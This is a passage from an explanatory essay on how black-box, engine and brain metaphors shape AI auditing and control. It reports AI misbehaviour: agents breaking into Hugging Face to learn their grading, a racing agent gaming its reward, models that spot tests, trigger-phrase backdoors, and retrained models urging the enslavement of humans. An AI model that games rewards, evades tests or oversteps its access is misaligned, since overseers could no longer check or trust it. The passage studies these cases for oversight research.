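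- **Similarity to real use.** The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and only the version of the model that the testers used.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model's training so that it gives harmful answers whenever a request contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in one ordinary request in ten million, 10,000 ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it. The bound would be correct for ordinary use, but an attacker who knew the phrase would succeed every time. Models that can tell a test from real use create a similar problem.

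Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers can support some of these assumptions, for instance by sampling requests from real use. But no sample of ordinary requests can show what a determined attacker will find.

### How much access an audit needs

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of whether a system meets stated requirements. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading private models relied mainly on queries. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, an auditor can see the weights and the values that units produce as the model runs, and can train the model further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. They also introduce "outside-the-box" access, which covers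 documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

Part of their argument is that when a chatbot combines a model with a filter that blocks harmful text, an auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell which of them prevented the harm. If it was the filter, the audit gives little evidence of what would happen if a thief copied the weights and ran the model alone. Safety training can also be shallow. Researchers have almost entirely undone it by training models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only send queries can't check for this, because the check requires retraining the model.

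Language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached those decisions, so asking the model to explain itself is not a substitute. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user's opinions, as an example of a case where looking inside the model would help. An auditor who can only query the model could compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, and argue from those examples that it treats them alike. An auditor with white-box access could also train a second program to guess the user's politics from the values the model computes internally. If the program did no better than chance, that would be stronger evidence, since a model that doesn't represent a user's politics can't adapt to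 them. It would not be proof, because a better program might find a signal that the first one missed.

Full access to a system does not guarantee an answer to every question about it. Cohen proved that no procedure can recognise every computer virus, even if it can read the whole program. The case for opening the box is that auditors with full access find more faults and have better evidence about their causes.

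Some companies have defended the engineer's view. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right about source code, because an inspector could read all the software around a neural network without learning much about the network's behaviour. That behaviour depends mostly on the weights, so the argument doesn't justify withholding them.

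*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for testing from outside. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such access works for any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger forms. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test or the company later changes the product. Still, the two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both regard outside tests as useful and the second leaves open when auditors need more access.

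Developers' main objection to deeper access is that their models or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

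The debate has since moved from whether auditors need more access to how much they need, and for which models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) compares black-, grey- and white-box access with having no outside access before release. According to the paper, having no access carries the least security risk and requires the least capacity, but even grey-box access can make evaluations more accurate.

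In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for all developers of the most capable models. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

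They also found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave assessors more access, they usually set the terms in private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

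Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The list of deadlines also gives no minimum level of access, which matters at least as much as the hiring, because anything from a set of queries to a full inspection could meet the commitment.

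### Do people want the box opened?

People demand more explanation from algorithms than from other people. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* report three experiments, each with about 200 Americans, on whether a decision-maker should have to explain exactly how it reached a judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average demand for explanation was 5.79 for an algorithm that assessed a defendant and 5.17 for a judge. The gap was larger for screening job applicants (5.66 against 4.73) and smaller for reading medical scans (5.77 against 5.43).

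Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In three further experiments, with about 400 people each, they asked participants how well they understood the way a judge, recruiter or radiologist makes a decision, or the way an algorithm makes the same decision. Half rated their understanding straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people know.

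| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first (1 to 7) | Rating after explaining (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing a defendant | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

After participants had to explain the decisions, their ratings fell much more for humans than for algorithms. The gap between judge and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, though the recruiter still rated 0.80 points above the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, people's assumption that a judge thinks as they would. In a follow-up experiment, some participants first read that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending, and others read that they are bad at it. After the explanation task, the judge's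 rating fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The same information made no reliable difference to the illusion about the algorithm.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar illusion about doctors in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, which reports five experiments with 2,699 people. These results suggest that machines seem more opaque than humans partly because people overestimate how well they understand other humans. They don't show that humans and machines are equally opaque in practice, since a lawyer can question a witness and an appeal court can require a judge to give reasons. Bonezzi and colleagues also asked about unspecified algorithms and did not vary the phrase "black box", so their experiments can't show how the metaphor itself affects opinion.

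Offering explanations can create an illusion too. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A law giving people a right to an explanation might therefore reassure many who never ask for one.

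*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, that examined what people would give up for an explanation. The researchers described an interpretable system as one whose decisions people can understand in non-technical terms, which is a looser standard than tracing a network's internal computations. In the first study, 170 people rated how important interpretability was for 20 uses of AI, assuming the system was accurate. The typical rating on a 5-point scale was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In representative samples from both countries, ratings averaged about 3.7 across all uses.

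Another study varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources in the same five situations, such as the allocation of vaccines. People rated interpretability 0.85 points higher when more was at stake and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce. Among systems with accuracies from 60% to 90%, people valued interpretability only slightly less in the more accurate ones.

The pattern changed when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Two of the studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, used a slider that ran from a completely accurate system nobody could explain to a completely explainable one with no accuracy. On average, people preferred accuracy, and more so when stakes were high. But the preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and in the larger study the effect of the stakes was tiny. The slider may also have favoured accuracy,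 because few people would want a system that is never right, however easy it is to explain.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England that gave people more time and more realistic options. In 2019, 36 jurors heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that matched the expert, and an unexplained one that was more accurate than the expert. For diagnosing strokes, 31 jurors chose the unexplained system, and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients. Only 9 chose it for recruitment and 8 for criminal justice, where 15 chose the fully explained system.

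The jurors distinguished between uses instead of making a general demand to open the box. A patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant may want to know what to improve or whether the process was biased. But the researchers told the jurors how accurate each system was. Outside an experiment, someone has to measure accuracy, usually by testing the system on a sample, and the result may not hold for a new hospital or a different group of patients. People who choose accuracy over explanation therefore rely on the quality of those tests.

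### The people outside the box

Critics object that the metaphor draws attention to the contents of the box and away from the people around it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that it can play down the human decisions and value judgments behind a system and make the technology look impossible to change. Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Through the Looking-Glass* that the metaphor implies opening the box would reveal whatever is hidden, and that this discourages people from asking who stands outside the box and how it came to exist.

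In 2018 the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or being able to govern it. In their view, an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions that build and use it, so accountability requires examining them too. For a neural network, that means finding out who made the choices about training data, rewards and release, which can't be learned from the weights.

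Officials can also use the metaphor as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine distribution plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone with access to the formula could have read it and asked who chose its rules.

Opacity remains a problem even when everyone knows who is responsible, although the criticism is right about what the metaphor leaves out. Suppose a hospital names everyone who chose the training scans and goals for a diagnostic network, and the network then misses a tumour. A patient might discover that all the scans came from one type of machine, which could explain the error. But if the scans were well chosen, none of the people named may be able to say what in the image caused the error. The hospital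 would then not know which other tumours the network is likely to miss, even though the patient would know whom to question.

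## The engine and other machines

When a car breaks down, its owner expects a mechanic to find the cause, because a designer gave every part a job. People who call a neural network an engine bring that expectation to AI. An engine also has a specification, and a mechanic can replace one part without changing what the others are for. An operator starts the engine, watches the gauges and can slow it down or switch it off. If Gentner is right that people carry over connected systems of relations, a listener who hears only about the engine's power may assume that AI has an operator and an off switch too.

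Much of the machine comparison holds for an AI product. A company that sells a chatbot writes a specification for it, and engineers can separately replace the filters, usage limits and logs around the model. The comparison fits the model itself less well, because its weights come from training. Engineers may therefore be able to replace a faulty filter without being able to replace a faulty part of the model.

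### Tools, brakes and governors

The tool is the simplest of the machine comparisons, and *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the metaphors Americans commonly offer for AI. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, so the person holding it controls everything it does. This describes a translation program fairly well if the user reads each result. It fits an AI agent less well, because the user sets a goal and the software chooses the steps. For example, an agent asked to tidy a disk may delete files that the user never chose to delete.

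People who compare AI to a car usually have its brakes in mind. In a 2016 post, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote that robots could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answers that the people LeCun was criticising expect a machine that pursues its stated goal and damages whatever the goal left out, not a malevolent one. A route planner whose only goal is to cut travel time, for example, might send lorries past a school. Brakes help a driver who sees the hazard in time, but in this case there may be nobody looking for it.

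Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that we can't stop the bus but we can steer it. The bus stands for the progress of the whole field rather than a single system, and the comparison presents stopping as impossible without giving a reason. A company can switch off a model on its own servers even if no one can halt the industry.

A governor controls an engine's speed without a human operator. In the version James Watt fitted to steam engines from 1788, the engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it runs too slowly, they drop and open the valve. Engineers call this feedback control, because the machine's output adjusts its input.

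Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose each adjustment cancels a fraction k of the error in speed:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If an engine is running 10 revolutions per minute too fast and each correction subtracts k times the current error from its speed, a k of 0.5 shrinks the error to 5 and then 2.5. With a k of 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 and then to 22.5, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out in *On Governors* (1868) when such disturbances die away and when they grow.

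Developers can build something similar around an AI agent, such as a monitor that pauses the agent when it attempts a risky action. A governor's arms respond directly to speed, but nobody can measure harm directly, so developers use substitutes, such as a second model's rating of each action. An agent can score well on such a substitute and still do harm.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyses AI using STAMP, a safety engineering method that treats people, organisations and machines as one control structure. An analyst using it would look for the cause of an accident in the model, but also in problems such as a late report or an unclear instruction. This avoids a weakness of the engine comparison, which can lead people to look only at the machinery.

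### The jet engine

LeCun has also compared AI to the turbojet, setting the comparison in different years. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI (getting it to act as its developers or users intend) is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expected safety to come from repeated refinement, as it did with cars and aeroplanes, and thought that small errors might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. TechSpot, citing the BBC, reports a version set in 1930, where the point is that nobody had yet invented the turbojet, just as nobody had yet invented human-level AI. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with TIME, he sets the comparison in 1960 and imagines engineers building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people aboard without testing it, which "would be stupid".

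The 1920 version of the comparison suggests that safety work is premature, because there was no design yet to make safe. In the 1960 version the aircraft exists, and the reassurance comes from expecting its makers to test it.

The turbojet comparison also concerns a different kind of machine from today's chatbots. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that models that produce text one piece at a time are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In the TIME interview, he proposes systems whose built-in objectives prevent any output that breaks the rules. A reader who concludes from the turbojet comparison that current chatbots are under control therefore disagrees with LeCun.

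In an editor's note to the interview, TIME pointed out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. The authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators then put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it.

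That kind of learning depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. Each accident destroyed one aircraft and left wreckage to study, and the authorities could ground every other aircraft of the same type. Nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of a model. LeCun and the critics disagree about whether a serious AI accident would stay small enough to learn from. The history of jets can't settle that disagreement, because no faulty jet could do damage far beyond its own crash.

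### Steam before thermodynamics

Another argument from engines is that practice comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published an analysis of how much work heat can do, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Yann LeCun used the example in 2017 to answer Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher who had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun was defending a way of doing research, but other people take the argument further and conclude that society can manage neural networks before anyone can explain them.

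The history of boilers supports part of that conclusion. Early engines worked at low pressure, but high-pressure engines spread after Watt's patent expired in 1800, and their boilers could explode. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's engines blew up at Greenwich and killed four people. Trevithick blamed careless operation and responded by fitting a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water fell too low, releasing steam before the boiler burst. These devices required no theory of heat and work, although operators could defeat a safety valve by tying it down or adding weight to it.

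Steamboats on American rivers competed on speed, and a federal count listed 233 explosions from 1816 to 1848, with more than 2,500 deaths. Congress ordered inspections in 1838 but gave inspectors no clear standard. Meanwhile, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used government money to test competing explanations for the explosions. It rejected a popular theory that water inside boilers turned into hydrogen and blew them up, and found that a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently. An act of 1852 set a pressure limit, required engineers to hold licences and made inspectors test the boilers of passenger steamboats with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Deaths from explosions then fell.

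So people did make boilers safer without waiting for thermodynamics, which mainly explains how much work an engine can get from heat. But they needed some understanding of why boilers burst. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly:

stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

At a working pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the wall of a boiler with a radius of 20 inches and a thickness of a quarter of an inch is under a stress of 8,000 pounds per square inch. At a test pressure of 150, the stress is 12,000. Stress rises in proportion to pressure, so a boiler that survives the test has a margin at its working pressure, as long as its condition doesn't change.

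Neural networks have no known equivalent of boiler pressure. Nobody can rank all requests from mild to severe so that passing the severe ones guarantees passing the rest, and a model that refuses a thousand blunt requests for a poison recipe may still answer a polite one. Some models, unlike boilers, can also distinguish an inspection from ordinary use. Inspecting AI systems is still worthwhile, but a pass covers much less than it does for a boiler.

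Even for boilers, passing an inspection applied only to the machine as the inspectors saw it. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people, about two weeks after an inspection. After that inspection, a mechanic had repaired a leaking boiler with a patch thinner than the original plate, and many accounts list the patch among the causes. By the formula above, a thinner wall is under more stress at the same pressure.

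In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, argued that people put both early steam power and software to dangerous uses faster than they learned how these technologies fail. Read this way, the steam engine is a poor argument for waiting to regulate. The United States took more than three decades after the first steamboat explosions to pass an effective law, and most of the people harmed during the delay were passengers and crew.

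### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a machine under ordinary control. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider it a major technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet.

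"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes what a system can do from its power to change the world around it. The paper predicts that AI will keep getting more capable. But loss of control requires that capability to turn into power, and the paper argues that people can prevent this by limiting what a system is allowed to access. People who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that such limits would work, so they concentrate on making sure that a very powerful system would have acceptable aims.

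Fraudulent email illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor look outside the model for safeguards. Whether a persuasive message is for marketing or theft depends on the user's plans, which the model can't access. Training the model to refuse such requests would either block honest users or miss criminals. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor borrow most of their controls from older engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set threshold, much as Trevithick's lead plug did in a steam boiler. "Least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. They reject the idea that a person should approve every action, because the reviewer ends up approving actions without checking them or the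 company loses to a less careful competitor. They also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that robbed a shop when asked to fetch paperclips quickly would not be given more responsible work.

The essay lists steamboats among industries that once competed by neglecting safety. It argues that such races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. The boiler laws fit that account, but they also show how long the process can take.

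The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. It accepts that control is valuable while AI is near human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But the group expects AI to help improve itself and far surpass that level within 2 to 10 years of the reply, and thinks ordinary safeguards would then fail. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

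The reply also questions how carefully institutions adopt AI. The original essay pointed to slow, cautious adoption in fields such as medicine, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. A boiler had an owner who bought it and an engineer who ran it, but a hospital may not know that a doctor is consulting a chatbot on a private account, and so may not know to supervise its use.

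In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor again argued that AI could be controlled without being aligned, and wrote that this did not "even seem particularly hard". They also rejected the reply's central premise, because they thought obstacles in the outside world would limit AI's power no matter how much its design improved.

A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss an evaluation in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Known methods would have prevented this, they write, but OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that they were too confident companies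 would take basic precautions.

They also say they paid too little attention to risks that arise before release, while a company is developing and testing a model. The Institute for Law & AI had noted a similar gap in rules that treat AI as a product. The Hugging Face break-in falls within that gap because it harmed an outside company before the agents went on sale.

The incident gives each side some support. Ordinary safeguards would have worked, as the engine comparison suggests, but one of the world's best-resourced developers did not use them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the same safeguards would hold against much more capable agents, and the incident can't show that. Kapoor and Narayanan remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it, and they expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

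### Retraining one skill and changing others

Safeguards around a model don't depend on understanding its insides, but repairing the model does, and here the comparison with an engine's parts fails most clearly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerns ethics, politics or people.

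The researchers then asked the retrained model about other subjects. Their eight main questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and what a bored user might try. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. A second model graded the answers, and the researchers compared several versions of the training:

| Training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
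|---|---|
| No further training | 0% |
| Flawed code, with no warning | about 20% |
| Secure code | about 0% |
| Flawed code that the user requested for a security class | about 0% |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase is present, tested without the phrase | under 0.1% |
| The same model, tested with the phrase | about 50% |

In the security-class version, the code had the same kinds of flaws, but the user had asked for them, and the model's other behaviour hardly changed. So the flaws alone can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the original version harms a user who trusts it.

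The headline rate calls for some caution because the researchers selected the eight questions. About 6% of answers were misaligned on a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance. The rate also varied between models, and was about 5% on the main questions for an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of up to 50%.

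In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

Changing one part of an engine can affect others, as when an unbalanced wheel wears out a bearing, but an engineer can trace the effect through the shaft that connects them. A large model's skills share weights, as the junk-mail unit's two messages did, but on a far larger scale. Nobody had a diagram that connected training a model on insecure code to its opinions about enslaving humans.

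For a company that retrains a model, the practical question is what to test afterwards. If it checks only the code, it will learn nothing about the other answers. If it also asks general questions and 6% of the answers are misaligned, 50 independent answers give it a good chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%

The model with the trigger phrase shows the problem in less than 0.1% of answers when the phrase is absent, so the same 50 answers would reveal it less than 5% of the time. This also weakens the expectation that people can learn whether to trust a system by trying it on minor tasks first, since a good record in one job is poor evidence about another if somebody has retrained the model in between.

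The damage is sometimes easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's behaviour. They also found an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters in text, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. This pattern is the closest thing in this research to a faulty part, but nobody designed it, and the researchers found it only after the model had misbehaved.

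### Responsibility without an explanation

The engine comparison is most useful for deciding who is responsible. When a boiler explodes, any blame falls on the people who built it, ran it and profited from it, not on the boiler. Congress wrote that principle into the steamboat law of 1838, which told courts to presume the owner negligent if a boiler burst and injured someone, unless the owner could prove otherwise. An injured passenger did not have to explain the explosion, which few experts at the time could have done.

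A similar rule could help someone harmed by a neural network that nobody can fully explain. Narayanan and Kapoor hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and in 2026 they added that companies should be liable for what their agents do. Assigning responsibility this way requires working out who changed the system last, but not whether a model "decides" anything. A firm that retrains another company's model is in much the same position as the mechanic who patched the *Sultana*'s boiler, because it changed the system after the last inspection and is best placed to test it again.

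## The brain and the thing that is grown

An engine's designer can say what each part is for, but nobody designed the brain. People who compare a neural network to a brain therefore tend to expect less of its makers and more of the network, which they may suppose has a will of its own. Scientists first made the comparison before the technology existed, when they were trying to explain the brain.

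### From nerve cells to "neural networks"

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of the nerve cell. Their cell fires if enough of its inputs are firing and none of those inputs is a veto. Otherwise it stays silent. A cell with two ordinary inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs do, which is the logical operation "and". With a threshold of 1, the same cell computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these cells could work out complicated logical statements, and suggested that the brain might do the same. Two years later the mathematician John von Neumann took their model, which treated the brain as a computer, and used its cells to describe the design of an electronic computer.

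Journalists took the comparison much further. Baria and Cross list 1940s titles such as "It Thinks With Electrons" and the 1949 book *Giant Brains or Machines That Think*. These machines only carried out steps that people had programmed or wired in advance. People called them brains because they did hard sums quickly, and nobody seriously doubted that humans controlled them.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, which he presented as a model of how the brain stores information. When a perceptron gives a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusts its connections, much as in the junk-mail example. That July, the US Navy, which paid for the work, showed reporters a simulation that could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk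 and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

The brain comparison helped readers imagine that a machine that sorted marked cards could one day be conscious, though the two abilities are very different. As Gentner's account of analogy would predict, people who think a machine learns like a brain naturally infer that it has a brain's other properties too.

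In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Interest returned in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a method of training several layers by working backwards from the error. In the best-known paper on the method, published in 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams wrote that in its current form it was not a plausible model of learning in brains. By then "neural network" was the usual name for the technology, and it has remained so.

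### Similar parts, different learning

The name "neural network" is accurate in that brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple units and learn by changing the connections between them. Learning also produces some similar results in both. Neuroscientists have found cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person, popularly called "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, and Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers found very similar units in AI models. The researchers also traced how a unit that responds to cars relies on units that respond to wheels in the lower part of the picture.

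Artificial neural networks learn differently from brains. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error. A brain has no obvious way to do this, because a nerve cell sends its signals in one direction and has no access to the strengths of connections further along. Neuroscientists still debate whether brains achieve something similar by other means.

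Networks also need far more material. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words:

11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000 times as many

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read all the training data. Parents don't hear everything people say to their child, but they have a much better idea of the child's education than a developer can get by reading that data.

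A brain keeps changing with experience, but the weights of a typical chatbot stay fixed after training, while people use it. A user who scolds the chatbot may change its answers for the rest of the conversation, but the change won't last beyond that unless the company later trains it on the exchange.

Developers can also do things to a network that no teacher or surgeon can do to a brain. They can copy it exactly, change one weight in the copy and compare how the two versions answer the same question. If retraining goes wrong, they can restore a saved version. Amodei points out that data is much easier to collect on artificial networks than on biological ones. In these respects, the brain comparison makes a network sound less correctable than it is.

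The comparison is weakest on bodies and drives. As Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), living things have a drive to survive and keep their bodies stable, but language models do not. A model does not get hungry, and it has no process that corresponds to keeping warm.

A system can pursue an unwanted goal without having a body to look after. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, describes a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to steer a boat in a racing video game. The researchers rewarded the program for its score, and it learned to go round in circles, hitting the same high-scoring target. The boat repeatedly crashed into walls and caught fire, and it never finished the race. If anything, a survival drive would have made the program behave better.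 A system's lack of biological drives is therefore a weak reason to expect it to obey.

### A comparison that runs both ways

Most metaphors work in one direction. People say that love is a journey, but "a journey is love" would mean something else. Baria and Cross describe the brain and the computer as an unusual pair because people use each to explain the other, and the two meanings get mixed together. A neuroscientist may explain the retina by comparing it to a camera's image sensor, while an engineer may explain a computer's working memory by comparing it to a person's. In everyday speech, people lack the "bandwidth" for a task and laptops go to "sleep". The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations.

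Baria and Cross think this exchange credits computers with too much wisdom and human minds with too little complexity. Computer scientists have long had similar worries. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned in the 1970s that treating machines like people could lead to treating people like machines. Edsger Dijkstra complained in 1985 that articles on computer-assisted learning reduced education to something like training reflexes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about chatbots.

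The argument matters for control because people who picture an AI system as a brain inside a single head will look inside the system for the source of its behaviour. Baria and Cross want them to look at the people around it as well. They cite a common estimate that preparing the data takes at least 80% of the work of making a machine-learning model, not counting the work of the many people who produced the data.

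Their example is a police force that trains a program on past arrests to predict where crime will happen. The program points to the Black and Brown neighbourhoods where officers made most of those arrests. Officers then patrol these neighbourhoods more heavily, make more arrests there and feed the new records back into the program, which points to the same places with more confidence. The program's weights are only one part of this loop. A police chief could break it by changing the patrols or the records, without opening the "brain".

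### What people expect of a brain

Developers say that they reward or penalise a model, much as people describe teaching and disciplining one another. In training, a reward is a number used to calculate how to change the model's weights. The model doesn't need to want the reward or remember getting it. A child who has learned a rule can often explain it and apply it to a new case, but a developer has to test whether training a model on one kind of request has affected how it responds to another.

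"Teaching" prepares people better than "repairing" for some of the surprising effects of retraining a model. The models that Betley and colleagues retrained on insecure code then gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. A mechanic would not expect a new valve to affect the steering, but a parent knows that a child who gets away with cheating at one thing may start cheating at others. This similarity between models and children doesn't prove that the same process is at work in both.

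A brain is also hard to read, and so is a large network, though developers can measure every unit in the network. Comparing their methods to a brain scan raises separate questions about what such measurements prove.

In the people we know, aims and feelings come together, and someone who pursues a goal usually cares about reaching it. Freire and colleagues separate the two using psychologists' distinction between agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and experience, which covers states such as pain, pleasure and consciousness. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other. The racing boat had a little agency and gave no sign of experience, yet it was already a control problem. If some future system could suffer but could do nothing except answer questions, people might owe it consideration without having to fear it.

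The brain comparison makes it easy to confuse having goals with having feelings. A listener who accepts that a model has goals may assume it also has feelings, and one who is sure it has no feelings may conclude that it can't have troublesome goals.

### The dispute over model welfare

In the autumn of 2026, companies disputed whether people owe an AI model any consideration, and the dispute was largely about control. It arose from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a document it published that January and uses to train its model Claude. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have and discusses what Claude might be. In a passage that Suleyman quotes, Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally), but that the question is "live enough to warrant caution".

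The company acted on this in February, after retiring an older model, Claude Opus 3. Staff interviewed the model about its preferences, and when it produced a request to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", they set up a blog for it.

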